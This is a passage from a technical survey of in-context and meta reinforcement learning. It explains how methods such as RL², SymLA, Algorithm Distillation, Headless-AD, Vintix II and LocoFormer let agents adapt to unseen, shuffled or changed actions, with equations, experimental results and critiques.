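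An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights slowly, over many tasks, to raise the total reward across all episodes on each task. Because the tasks differ, the network can get a high total only if it uses its first steps to find out which task it is in. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network learns through changes in its hidden state.

Duan and colleagues tested this on multi-armed bandits, a standard problem resembling a row of slot machines. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise, so the agent has to weigh trying other arms against pulling the best one so far. Every problem had new probabilities. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the network collected an average total reward of 83.5, compared with 49.9 for random choice and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a strategy mathematicians designed for such problems. With 50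 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to copy the choices of the Gittins index, it matched that strategy, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning that had set its weights.

They also generated random tasks with 10 states and five actions. With 10 episodes to learn each task, the network did better than all the hand-designed algorithms (156.2 against 150.2 for the best of them). With 100 episodes it fell slightly behind (1,914 against 1,974).

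But the network's last layer is like the Atari network's, so a network trained on 10 arms cannot pull an eleventh.

### Why the order of the controls matters

In *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021) explained why such a network may also depend on the order of its actions. In simplified form, it computes each number in its new hidden state, and each action's score, as

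$$y_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i x_i\, v_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $x$ contains all the network's inputs, including its previous hidden state and the last reward, and σ is a fixed function. Because each output $j$ has its own weights $v_{ij}$, training can give each action its own learning procedure.

Kirsch and colleagues give the example of two-armed bandits whose first arm pays much more than the second throughout training. Suppose the arms pay with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that always pulls the first arm averages 90 payouts in 100 pulls. An agent that pulls each arm five times and then stays with the better one averages about 86, so training favours the first agent, which learns nothing from its pulls. If the arms are swapped after training, the first agent averages 10 payouts, while the second still averages about 86.

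Ordinary gradient descent has no such bias towards one arm, because it updates every weight in a layer by the same rule. Kirsch and colleagues wanted a recurrent network with the same property.

### One rule for every connection

Their system, SymLA (symmetric learning agents), replaces each weight between an input and an output with a small recurrent network. All these small networks share the same weights, θ, but each has its own memory. In outline, the network on the connection from input $i$ to action $j$ updates its memory $h_{ij}$ as follows:

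$$h_{ij} \leftarrow f_\theta\big(h_{ij},\; o_i,\; p_j,\; r,\; \overrightarrow{m}_j,\; \overleftarrow{m}_i\big), \qquad \overrightarrow{m}_j = \sum_i g(h_{ij}), \qquad \overleftarrow{m}_i = \sum_j g'(h_{ij})$$

Here $o_i$ is the value of input $i$, $p_j$ is 1 if the agent has just taken action $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $r$ is the last reward. The message $\overrightarrow{m}_j$ combines information from all the connections to action $j$, and $\overleftarrow{m}_i$ combines information from all the connections to input $i$. The functions $g$ and $g'$, which turn memories into messages, are also the same for every connection. The first number in $\overrightarrow{m}_j$ is the score of action $j$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

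The grid robot has four moves and one input for each of its 25 cells, so it would have 100 copies of the rule, one for each pair of cell and move. If it moves right from the cell next to the charger and receives its reward, only the copy that connects this cell with "right" receives an active input, an active action and a reward together. The rule can then store in that copy's memory that the move is worth repeating. If an engineer swaps the wires of "up" and "right", the copy for "up" receives the same combination and stores the same thing.

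If the robot gains the ability to jump, the programmer adds 25 copies of the rule with fresh memories. This adds no new weights, so every weight in the enlarged network is already trained.

This design needs a lot of computation. Kirsch and colleagues trained the shared weights with evolution strategies, a method that tries many randomly altered versions of the weights and moves towards those that get the most reward. Outside the bandit tests, their settings (20,000 updates, 512 versions, 10 evaluations of 500 steps each) add up to about 51 billion simulated steps. SymLA also runs about 256 times slower than an RL² network if it has one copy of the rule for each of that network's weights, though fewer copies may be enough.

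### Extra arms and shuffled controls

Kirsch and colleagues first changed the number of arms in a bandit. They measured regret, the reward that an agent loses compared with always pulling the best arm, over 100 pulls. The payout probabilities were independent draws between 0 and 1, which makes it possible to calculate the regret of random choice for comparison:

| Arms in the test | Agent trained with 8 arms | Agent trained with 10 arms | Agent trained with 12 arms | Random choice (calculated) |
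|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 20 | 17 |
| 8 | 13 | 13 | 15 | 39 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 | 16 | 41 |
| 12 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 42 |

An agent trained with eight arms did as well on 12 arms as an agent trained with 12. Generalizing down to two arms worked much less well, and the agent trained with 12 arms did no better there than random choice. Agents trained only with two arms learned a specialized solution that generalized poorly to more arms. The shared rule lets the network run with any number of arms, but what it learns can still be specific to the number it trained with.

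The extra arms are unseen actions, but unusually simple ones. Pulling an arm only gives a reward, so this test cannot show whether SymLA would work out that a jump covers two cells. Each test also kept the same arms for all 100 pulls. If a new arm appeared halfway through, the agent would have to choose it over arms it already knew were good. An ordinary Q-learning agent ignored its new jump in that situation.

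Kirsch and colleagues next tested the effect of order by training agents on three small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and then shuffling the observations and actions. SymLA performed as well as before, because it works out at the start of every task which control does what. The RL² network did as well as SymLA in the original order but failed after the shuffle. Shuffling only moved familiar actions to different outputs, and each task has only two or three actions.

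The drawback of this flexibility is that SymLA starts without useful assumptions. In a grid with a heart worth +1 and a trap worth −1, the RL² network went straight for the heart, whereas SymLA began with rewards near zero and improved with experience. When Kirsch and colleagues swapped the two rewards, the RL² network kept collecting hearts and lost points, while SymLA learned to collect traps.

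Finally, they trained SymLA in a grid world and tested it on the pole, where it improved with practice but the RL² network did not. Grid observations contain only zeros and ones, while the pole's observations vary continuously, so for this test they multiplied the observations by a new random matrix in each 500-step training run. Other researchers have also applied this kind of scrambling to actions.

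### Scrambling the controls in training

In his doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) orders such systems by how much they depend on built-in structure rather than varied training data. SymLA has less built-in structure than methods that keep gradient descent, but more than plain networks such as RL². Scrambling makes a fixed habit useless in training, without building symmetry into the network.

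Lu, Schroecker and colleagues (2023), in *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, took the idea from *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022). At the start of each run, their system picks a random environment and two random matrices. One turns the environment's observation $o$ into 12 numbers. The other turns the agent's two outputs, $a$, into commands for the motors:

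$$o' = M_o\, o, \qquad a' = M_a\, a$$

Suppose a robot can drive sideways and forwards, and in one run

$$M_a = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the agent outputs (1, 0), the robot moves 0.6 to the right and 0.8 backwards. If it outputs (0, 1), the robot moves 0.8 to the right and 0.6 forwards. To move 1 to the right, the agent has to output (0.6, 0.8). In the next run, the matrix is different and the same output moves the robot differently. Memorizing outputs will therefore fail, but an agent can succeed in every run by testing its controls and remembering the results. The actual task is harder than this example because the agent sees the result only through the scrambled observation.

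Lu and colleagues used S5, a recurrent network that handles long sequences quickly, and modified it so that its memory could be cleared between tasks during training. The agent had to balance a pole without seeing any velocities, and in training it had 16 attempts with each new pair of matrices. Its performance improved from one attempt to the next and stayed good when it was given 32 attempts. An older type of recurrent network did not maintain its performance over 32 attempts, and seemed to have adapted to having exactly 16.

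### What transferred to unfamiliar environments

In a broader test, Lu and colleagues trained one network for two billion steps on six simulated control environments. The agent received no label for its environment. With new matrices, S5 did better in these environments than a common alternative network with memory. The researchers then tested the agent, without further training, on five held-out tasks.

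The agent did well on some tasks with unfamiliar rewards and dynamics, but it failed to swing up a pendulum. This was the only task that Lu and colleagues describe as completely unseen, with observations, actions and reward dynamics that were all absent from training. Training with many arrangements of its controls did not prepare the agent to control a new body.

The matrices may be part of the reason, because every control in a scrambled environment is a mixture of the same motors. The agent therefore learns to find familiar effects behind unfamiliar controls. No mixture of the grid robot's up, down, left and right produces a jump over an obstacle. The fixed number of outputs is a separate restriction. Two outputs can drive three motors only in combinations that lie on a plane, and Lu and colleagues chose only environments with at most two motor commands.

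A related system got further, at least according to its published summary. In *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2023) recorded a standard algorithm as it learned a task, keeping samples from successively better versions of its policy. They multiplied the recorded observations and actions by random matrices to turn each recording into many tasks. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the recorded actions, which requires it to reproduce the algorithm's improvement. Kirsch and colleagues report that the transformer learned in context on robot control problems absent from training, such as a reaching arm and a running two-legged "half cheetah". This was a workshop paper, and its slides label the results across environments "Early results!"

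The same slides justify scrambling on such a scale with earlier image-classification experiments, in which a transformer trained on few tasks memorized them. With more tasks, it learned to recognize which familiar task it faced, but it needed very many to learn unfamiliar kinds of tasks. *OmniRL* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in randomly generated worlds, where agents that specialized in recognizing tasks needed fewer samples on familiar ones but often failed to generalize. Sinii and colleagues give each discrete action, such as a tool in a puzzle, a random code, which makes fixed habits useless.

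### Vintix II: many domains, familiar formats

In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 928 million weights on 209 tasks from 10 domains, including robot hands, walking robots, driving, and heating and cooling buildings. The training data contain more than 700 million steps, recorded from expert agents with varying amounts of noise added to their actions. In training, the model receives an observation and a shuffled record of other steps from the same task, and learns to output the action the expert would have chosen. At test time its weights stay fixed, and only the record changes.

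The domains differ in how many numbers describe an observation and an action. Polubarov and colleagues grouped the tasks by format and gave each group its own input and output networks, which connect to a transformer that all groups share. The model uses neither the scrambling nor the symmetry described above.

They kept 46 tasks out of training. Most of these are new jobs for a known body, or known jobs under changed conditions:

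| Domain | What is new in the held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Robot arm | Five new jobs, such as locking a door |
| Pair of robot hands | Five new jobs, one with an unfamiliar format |
| Humanoid | Three new poses or movements |
| Walking robots | Gravity changed by 10 per cent, thicker surroundings |
| Driving | New roads |
| Building climate | Mixed weather, same types of building |
| Home energy | Later months of the same data |
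| Two-dimensional physics puzzles | Six new levels, including a walker and a lunar lander |

Only one held-out task, in which one robot hand passes an object to the other, had a combination of observation and action sizes that did not appear in training. The model has no input or output network of the right size, so it could not run the task, and Polubarov and colleagues gave the model a score of 0, the level of random actions. The domain's overall score is an interquartile mean, which discards the lowest quarter of results, so this zero lowers it less than it would lower a plain average.

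The physics puzzles come closest to testing unseen actions within a familiar format. In a new level, the same output numbers probably control different joints and thrusters, much as they would if the controls were scrambled. Polubarov and colleagues do not list this domain among those in which the model passed 75 per cent of expert performance on held-out tasks.

Those domains were driving (102 per cent), a set of simulated control systems (100), building climate (92) and home energy (78). In these tests, the model had a record of 2,500 expert steps from each new task. When it had to build that record itself from scratch, it did about as well in eight of the 10 domains, but worse with the robot arm and the robot hands. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models are still weak at exploring. This is the ability an agent needs most with an unfamiliar control, since no expert has yet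 recorded how to use it.

An agent may also do well from an empty record with little adaptation. On its training tasks, the model came close to expert level from the first episode in four domains, including driving and the simulated control systems, so its weights already held most of what it needed there. When Polubarov and colleagues gave it the same observation with longer and longer expert records, it chose from a narrower range of actions, so the record does influence its choices. But Run and Ding point out that tests with longer records or new tasks do not by themselves show whether an agent can recover after a change or reject outdated demonstrations.

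Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that models of this kind cannot transfer to entirely unseen domains because they depend on the number of their inputs and outputs, and they call removing this dependence an open problem. To pass an object between two hands, the model would need new input and output networks with untrained weights. The grid robot had the same problem when it gained its jump.

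## Working out unseen actions by trying them: Headless-AD

Headless-AD (Sinii et al., 2024) extends Algorithm Distillation (AD), a method that trains a transformer on records of other agents learning. It handles sets of discrete actions and has no output layer, so it avoids the size mismatch that kept Vintix II from running one of its tasks.

### Training on other agents' learning histories

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on each of many tasks. They saved everything the agents did, from their first random attempts to their final policies. Then they trained a transformer to predict each agent's next action from a long stretch of its record, by minimizing

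$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $n$ indexes the tasks, $o_t$ is the current observation, and $h_{t-1}$ is the record of earlier observations, actions and rewards. The loss is small when the transformer gives high probability to the action the recorded agent took.

Suppose the grid robot has to find a charger that it cannot detect until it gets there. At the start of a recorded history the robot wanders, and a hundred episodes later it drives straight to the charger. To predict an action from the middle of this history, the transformer has to infer what the robot has learned so far. When the transformer controls a robot, the history consists of its own attempts. It predicts what a learner with that history would do next, which is usually a little better than the earlier attempts, so its performance improves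 without any change to its weights.

The training data must therefore show agents improving. Laskin and colleagues trained one transformer on learning histories and another only on runs by fully trained agents. When they gave both a record of mediocre play, the first improved until it was nearly optimal, while the second stayed close to the level of the record. The record must also be long enough. In a small grid task, AD needed a record of two to four episodes to learn well.

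In one test of AD, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a nine-by-nine grid. The training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 (81²) possible combinations of key and door positions. AD came close to the best possible score on combinations that were mostly new to it. On the grid tasks, it matched RL², which had trained for a billion steps. In a three-dimensional maze that the agent saw as images, it came within 13 per cent of RL².

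AD also needed fewer steps to learn a new task than the algorithms it had learned from. In the grid tasks, 100 copies of the original agent acted in parallel and pooled what they learned, so each copy's record showed faster improvement than it would have made from its own experience alone. The transformer imitated this faster improvement. Laskin and colleagues got a similar gain from a single agent's record by keeping only every tenth episode.

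### What AD learns from the record and what it stores in its weights

In all the grid histories, the output for "up" moved the agent up. Only the goal's position varied between tasks, so AD had to learn to use its record to find the goal, but could store the direction of each move in its weights.

Laskin and colleagues trained AD on 10-armed bandit problems in which the rewards were usually under the odd-numbered arms, then tested it on problems in which they were usually under the even-numbered ones. AD did nearly as well as the hand-designed algorithm that had produced its training data, but RL² did not. Rewards were sometimes under even-numbered arms in training, which probably taught AD to check which arms give rewards.

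The direction of a move had no such exceptions. Sinii and colleagues tested this in a version of the grid task, Darkroom, in which each action is a sequence of three steps. Each step goes up, down, left or right or stays in place, which gives 5³, or 125, actions. The agent knows only its own coordinates and earns 1 when its path crosses a hidden goal cell. The researchers put 50 random actions in the training set, kept the other 75 for testing, and ran AD with five action sets:

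| Action set | Number of actions | Result for AD trained on the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Training actions | 50 | high success rate |
| Training actions in a new order | 50 | success rate falls |
| First 50 unseen actions | 50 | success rate falls |
| All unseen actions | 75 | cannot run without a new final layer |
| Training and unseen actions | 125 | cannot run without a new final layer |

Sinii and colleagues also trained AD with shuffled actions, which did not help. They concluded that a model must be designed to be independent of the order of its actions, but this experiment is not enough to show that. Shuffled training should have forced AD to learn what each action does from its record, and Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues reported that a transformer did learn this way from randomly mixed motor controls. Sinii and colleagues kept AD's architecture unchanged for the test, and they note elsewhere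 that AD's results depend heavily on its settings, so a larger or differently tuned network might have succeeded.

### Codes that carry no information

Headless-AD changes how the transformer reads and chooses actions. It represents each action with a code, a vector of random numbers. Unlike the vectors that Jain and colleagues computed from recordings, the code contains no information about what the action does.

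At the start of every training step, the system draws a new code for each action and uses it throughout the records in that step. The jump might have a different code in the next step, so the transformer cannot store the meaning of a code in its weights. It has to infer the meaning from the record, which may show that the robot moved two cells to the right each time the code appeared.

Headless-AD always uses random action codes, so the code for an unseen action is no less familiar to the network than the code for a training action. Sinii and colleagues considered learning a permanent code for each action, but a new action would then have no code, and an arbitrary one would be unlike anything the network had received in training.

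The system also places a list of all available actions' codes before the record, because otherwise the transformer would not receive the codes of actions it has not tried. If a robot gains a jump action before a run begins, the programmer adds a fifth code to the list, and the network needs no new weights.

To choose an action, the transformer outputs a vector $\hat e$ that is as long as a code, and the system compares it with the code $e_a$ of each available action:

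$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\hat e \cdot e_a}}{\sum_{a' \in A} e^{\hat e \cdot e_{a'}}}$$

The agent either draws an action from these probabilities or takes the most similar one, depending on the task. The comparison resembles Wolpertinger's search for the nearest product, except that the codes differ from run to run.

Suppose the output has a similarity of 1 to the code for "up", 0 to the codes for "down" and "left", 2 to the code for "right" and 4 to the code for the jump. The robot then jumps with 82 per cent probability and moves right with 11 per cent probability.

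All codes have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so the similarity between any two is zero. The transformer can therefore make one action more likely without also favouring another. If the codes for "jump" and "left" pointed in similar directions, an output close to the code for "jump" would also raise the probability of moving left.

Training uses a contrastive loss like the one in AGLO:

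$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{\hat e_t \cdot e_t/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in A} e^{\hat e_t \cdot e_a/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $e_t$ is the code of the action that the recorded agent took, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. With τ = 1, the loss in the example is 0.20 if the recorded robot jumped and 2.20 if it moved right. Training moves the output towards the code of the recorded action and away from the codes of the others.

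At test time, the system draws one set of codes and keeps it for the whole run. At the first step the agent can only guess, because the record is empty and the codes carry no information about the actions. Alchihabi and colleagues describe Headless-AD as inferring the representations of unseen actions from examples. More exactly, the representations are random codes, and the transformer infers what each one stands for.

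### More arms than in training

For the first tests, Sinii and colleagues generated 10,000 bandit problems with 4 to 20 arms and used Thompson sampling to record 300 pulls on each problem. This standard algorithm keeps a range of plausible payout rates for each arm, draws one value at random from each range, and pulls the arm with the highest draw.

In 95 per cent of the training problems, the odd-numbered arms were the better ones. The published code sample lists the arms' codes in order of arm number, so even though the codes are random, the transformer could in principle have learned to prefer those at odd positions. But Headless-AD performed almost as well as Thompson sampling both when the better arms were usually even-numbered and when all arms had the same chance of being good, so it had not learned to depend on position.

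They then tested the same model on problems with 20 to 50 arms. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and Thompson sampling scores 1, Headless-AD scored 0.97 with 20 arms, 0.98 with 30, 1.00 with 40 and 1.02 with 50. Headless-AD matched or beat AD even though the researchers retrained AD from scratch for each number of arms, and its advantage was clearest with many arms. However, they list only one configuration for AD in this task, and part of AD's weakness with 50 arms may come from using settings that did not suit that size.

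An agent can also do well on a problem with 50 arms without trying them all. When payout rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 50 arms pays out 98 per cent of the time on average, and the best of 20 picked at random pays out 95 per cent. An agent that ignored 30 of the arms would lose only about eight payouts in 300 pulls. Headless-AD tried about 19 different arms on average across its bandit tests.

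The contextual bandit is a harder version in which the best arm depends on the situation. Each arm and each situation has a vector of two numbers, and an arm's average reward is the dot product of its vector and the situation's. Headless-AD again trained with 4 to 20 arms and did about as well as LinUCB, the algorithm that had generated its data, across the numbers of arms tested. Retrained versions of AD matched LinUCB when there were few arms but failed to learn well when there were many. Sinii and colleagues also ran the model trained on contextual bandits on the simpler bandits, with a random vector in place of the situation's, and it did reasonably well.

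### Unseen moves in a dark room

In Darkroom, each action moves the agent, which has to combine moves to reach a goal, whereas a bandit arm only gives a reward or doesn't. Headless-AD was trained on histories that a Q-learning agent produced with the 50 training actions over 200 episodes per task. It was then run with all five action sets and with goals that were absent from training.

Headless-AD had about the same success rate with every action set, 0.87 on average, including the one made up entirely of unseen actions. A variant that behaved almost randomly scored 0.25. On the two larger sets, Headless-AD also beat versions of AD retrained for those sets. When the agent received an image of the grid instead of coordinates, Headless-AD maintained its performance while AD's dropped substantially. Sinii and colleagues attribute AD's drop to settings they had not adjusted for images.

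The random division of actions makes this test easier. On an open floor, the 125 sequences lead to only 25 positions relative to the start, because "up, up, stay" and "stay, up, up" end in the same cell. With a random split, on average about 85 per cent of the unseen actions end in the same cell as some training action. Sinii and colleagues recognized this and ran a second experiment, in which the training actions moved the agent zero, one or three cells and the 36 test actions moved it two cells. Headless-AD's performance dropped slightly but stayed far above random choice and above AD.

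That is better evidence of generalization to unseen actions, though a move of two cells falls between moves of one and three. Every action only moves the agent a short distance across the floor, so the test does not cover new kinds of action, such as picking up an object or opening a door.

### Which parts matter

Sinii and colleagues removed or replaced one part of Headless-AD at a time and tuned the settings again for each variant. The bandit scores use the same scale as before, and the Darkroom figures are averages over the five action sets:

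| Version | Bandits, all sizes | 20 arms | 50 arms | Darkroom success | Darkroom actions tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 57 |
| Without the list of codes | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 55 |
| Codes not perpendicular | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 56 |
| Squared error as the loss | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 70 |

Without the list, the transformer can match the code of an untried arm only by chance, and its performance suffers more as the number of arms grows. Omitting the list matters less in Darkroom, where the agent has up to 1,000 episodes and the codes gradually enter its record anyway. Overlapping codes cause a similar loss in performance, which also grows with the number of arms.

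The variant in the last row differs in two ways. It learns to copy the exact code of the recorded action, and it always takes the nearest code instead of sampling from probabilities. In the bandits it tried only 2.4 arms on average and stuck with them. This is probably because a recorded agent that is still exploring could choose any of several arms next. The output with the smallest squared error is then the average of their codes, which is equally close to all of them and doesn't correspond to any actual arm. The contrastive loss allows several plausible arms to have high probability, so the agent can try them.

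In Darkroom, the same variant tried all the actions (70 on average across the five sets) and still did no better than random choice, so trying actions is not enough if the agent cannot use the results. The complete version tried 57 of the 70. The researchers had chosen its settings to maximize the sum of the final return and the share of actions tried.

### How far the method can grow

All three are toy environments, and Sinii and colleagues name more complex ones as the next step. They also point out that the number of actions cannot exceed the length of a code without some loss, because a 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 perpendicular vectors. An agent with 1,000 actions would need codes of at least 1,000 numbers to avoid the kind of overlap that lowered the scores in the table.

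The length of the record also limits Headless-AD, as it does AD. In Darkroom the record covers at most 100 steps, so it cannot hold a trial of each of the 125 actions. The agent still does well because a few useful moves are enough to reach a goal. If only one action in 125 opened a door, the agent might find it, lose it from the record and have to find it again. Laskin and colleagues call episode length the main limitation of AD, because the record has to span several episodes and most environments of interest have long ones.

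The number of trials also grows with the number of actions, because learning what one code does doesn't help predict what another does. A description-based policy can use its recordings to recognize that a new ramp resembles an old one, but Headless-AD has to use the ramp to find out what it does. Sinii and colleagues warn that some trials could do harm before the agent has learned to avoid them.

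### When the set changes during a run

In every Headless-AD experiment, the action set stayed the same throughout each run. Run and Ding treat a mid-run change as a stricter problem because the record still contains actions from the old set.

The harm done by the old entries depends on the change. If the grid robot loses "left", the programmer can delete that code from the list and from the comparison, so the robot cannot choose it. If the robot gains a jump, the old entries remain correct, but the robot has to try a code that is not in its record when it already has a good route. In Headless-AD's training histories, every action was available from the start, and a learner that had found a good route mostly kept to it. Headless-AD would probably imitate that and ignore the jump, as ordinary Q-learning did before MORPHIN restarted exploration.

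Swapping "up" and "down" makes the old entries false. An engineer who knows about the swap could give both moves new codes, and the old entries would then refer to codes no longer in use. Sinii and colleagues did not test this. If nobody notices the change, as with worn wheels, the codes stay the same and the old entries conflict with the new ones until the old ones drop out.

Run and Ding argue that the training data matter here as much as the architecture. Histories from unchanging tasks can teach a model that older successful behaviour remains trustworthy, and a model needs examples in which useful evidence becomes invalid. For changed controls, they propose reordering or rescaling the actions at a known moment while the goal stays the same. They suggest measuring how long the agent takes to recover and how much obsolete entries cost it:

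$$S_{\text{stale}} = J(\text{valid record}) - J(\text{valid and obsolete entries})$$

Here $J$ is the agent's average return. A further comparison would include an agent that reads only recent entries and one whose record is cut at exactly the right moment. An agent that always forgets quickly would do well after a single change but badly if the old controls came back, so Run and Ding also ask for tests in which old entries become useful again.

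### A robot whose actions change at every step

In robotic exploration, the action set can change with every decision. *Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* (Sastry, Poudel and Li, 2026) studies a simulated robot that maps an unknown area by growing a tree of points it could travel to. The tree gets so large, with about 57,000 points in the longest runs, that searching it slows the robot down, so a trained policy decides which points to delete.

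They originally planned to use Headless-AD's approach, treating the points as actions and representing each with a code. They dropped it because each deletion immediately changes which points are available next, so the agent would have no time to learn what any code does. They report no experiment with it, so this objection is untested. The tree's size would also have been an obstacle, since 57,000 perpendicular codes would need 57,000 numbers each.

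Their replacement policy outputs a probability map of the area, a mixture of up to 32 bell-shaped hills. The system looks up each point's position on the map and keeps the most probable points in each part of the area. A new point needs no trial because its position already describes it, much as recordings describe a tool in the 2020 method. The policy removed 96 per cent of the points, yet the robot explored at most 4.5 percentage points less of the area than it did without deletions. In the longest runs with dense obstacles, it explored slightly more with deletions, 34.2 per cent against 32.0. The robot's position works well here because it is easy to measure and bears directly on which points are redundant. The exact effect of an unfamiliar tool is usually harder to determine.

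### What followed

Later work on in-context reinforcement learning has mostly pursued other goals. For example, *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) changes the transformer's attention so that AD needs less training data and is easier to tune, but it does not address new actions. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives Headless-AD as its example of adapting to varying action sets.

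Three Headless-AD researchers also worked on later, larger models. *Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) trained one model with AD across several domains and described scaling beyond toy tasks as an open challenge. Its successor, Vintix II (Polubarov and colleagues), replaced AD with training on expert actions and added an output stage for continuous motor commands, where an agent may have several good but very different options. Random codes for a list of separate actions do not carry over directly to such commands, and Sinii and colleagues left the extension beyond separate actions to future work.

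The conventional design is also still used for small problems. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (October 2026) trains a transformer on records of actions and rewards, with a final linear layer that outputs a probability for each action.

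## Robots that adapt to unfamiliar bodies and broken motors: LocoFormer

Headless-AD picks one action at a time from a list. A walking robot's motors instead accept any command within a range, and a dozen or more of them need suitable commands many times a second to keep the robot upright. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) of the robotics company Skild AI trained one network to control legged and wheeled robots that were absent from its training, including robots that break or change while they walk.

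The network has the same outputs for every robot, but the effect of each output depends on the body, much as worn wheels changed the effect of the grid robot's "right" action.

### One list of joints for every robot

LocoFormer outputs a target position for each joint. A simple controller then turns each target into a torque, or twisting force. In its standard form, the controller computes

$$\tau = K_p\,(q^{*} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

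where $q^{*}$ is the target angle, $q$ the current angle, $\dot q$ the joint's speed, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are constants called gains. If the target is 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) ahead of a joint at rest, a robot with $K_p = 20$ applies 6 newton-metres and a robot with $K_p = 40$ applies 12. The same torque swings a light leg further than a heavy one, and it doesn't move a jammed joint at all.

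Robots also differ in how many joints they have. Liu and colleagues use a fixed list with enough entries for most current legged robots. Each robot takes the targets for its own joints and ignores the rest. Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion*, use a similar list with 32 entries for humanoid robots, and fill it with a simple rule:

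$$q_{\text{global}}[i] = \begin{cases} q_r^{(j)} & \text{if joint } j \text{ of robot } r \text{ belongs in entry } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A robot that consists only of two legs fills 12 entries. The Unitree G1 humanoid has 29 joints and fills every entry except three for the head. The left knee always has the same place in the list, so the network only has to adapt to how this particular knee responds, whereas SymLA would also have to find out which output controls it.

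### Training on invented robots

Liu and colleagues trained the network in simulation on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. They varied the joints and their order along the leg, the masses, the control gains and the joint limits. This technique, domain randomization, is common in robotics but usually covers small variations around one robot.

The generator follows common design principles and contains no measurements of any commercial robot. Some real robots do not follow its rules. The Berkeley Humanoid, for example, has two tilted hip joints per leg, while the generated two-legged robots have at most one.

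Each training episode uses one robot and consists of several trials. The robot practices for a random length of time, up to a maximum, before a final trial, and it can fall and restart any number of times during practice. As in RL², the memory persists across trials and training maximizes the total reward from all of them, so an early fall can be worthwhile if it helps the robot walk better later. The robot earns reward for moving at the commanded speed and loses some for wasted torque and rough movement. Training uses proximal policy optimization, as in Jain and colleagues' work.

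Liu and colleagues report that training the general policy took 500 times as much computation as training a specialist for one robot. This is very little computation per simulated robot, but a company with fewer than 500 kinds of robot would use less by training a specialist for each. The general policy would still have the advantage with a damaged robot, for which nobody has trained a specialist.

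### Eighteen seconds of memory

Earlier walking controllers usually kept a few hundred milliseconds of history. At 50 decisions per second, five seconds of experience is 250 entries, and the computation an ordinary transformer needs grows with the square of the number of entries.

LocoFormer uses Transformer-XL, which divides the history into segments. Each layer reads the current segment and the stored outputs of the layer below for the previous segment. Those outputs already contain information from the segment before that, so each additional layer extends the memory by one segment. With six layers and segments of 128 steps, the network can use the current segment and the six before it, a total of 7 × 128 = 896 steps, or about 18 seconds.

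This is an upper limit. On a robot, the network directly reads at most the last 255 steps, about five seconds. Older information affects its choices only if the stored results for those steps still contain it. Training also does not send corrections back into stored segments, so the network gets no direct signal about what to store for later segments.

### Ten robots from outside the training set

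Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer on simulated versions of ten real robots, with 1,000 randomized environments per robot and rough ground. They scored each policy by the average distance it covered towards a random goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared LocoFormer with three other policies. One received the robot's geometry but had a memory of only 64 steps, or 1.3 seconds. Another used an older kind of recurrent network, trained the same way as LocoFormer. The third was a specialist trained on the test robot itself.

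| Policy | Average of ten | G1 (humanoid) | TRON1 (two legs, no ankles) | A1 (four legs) | Go2-W (wheels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, first try | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| LocoFormer after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Short memory, knows the geometry | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Recurrent network | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
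| Specialist | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The short-memory policy almost matched LocoFormer on the G1 and the A1. Nearly half of its average deficit comes from TRON1, which balances on legs without ankle joints. The recurrent network was trained across trials but failed badly on the humanoids, so its low score reflects the choice of network more than the value of a long memory.

Liu and colleagues call the first-try result of 0.96 zero-shot, but some of it may come from in-context adaptation during the trial. The policy starts with no record of the robot and begins collecting one as soon as the robot moves.

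### Locked knees, stilts and a third attempt

The team then put the same policy on four physical robots from the manufacturer Unitree (G1, H1, Go2 and the wheeled Go2-W) and altered some of them:

| Change | First reaction | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One knee of a four-legged robot locked | tips forward | walks on three legs after 2–3 seconds |
| Wheels disabled while rolling | notices no progress from wheel commands | walks, then rolls again when the wheels return |
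| Stilts on the legs | takes a few unstable steps | walks steadily |
| Extra mass | changes its gait | keeps its balance |
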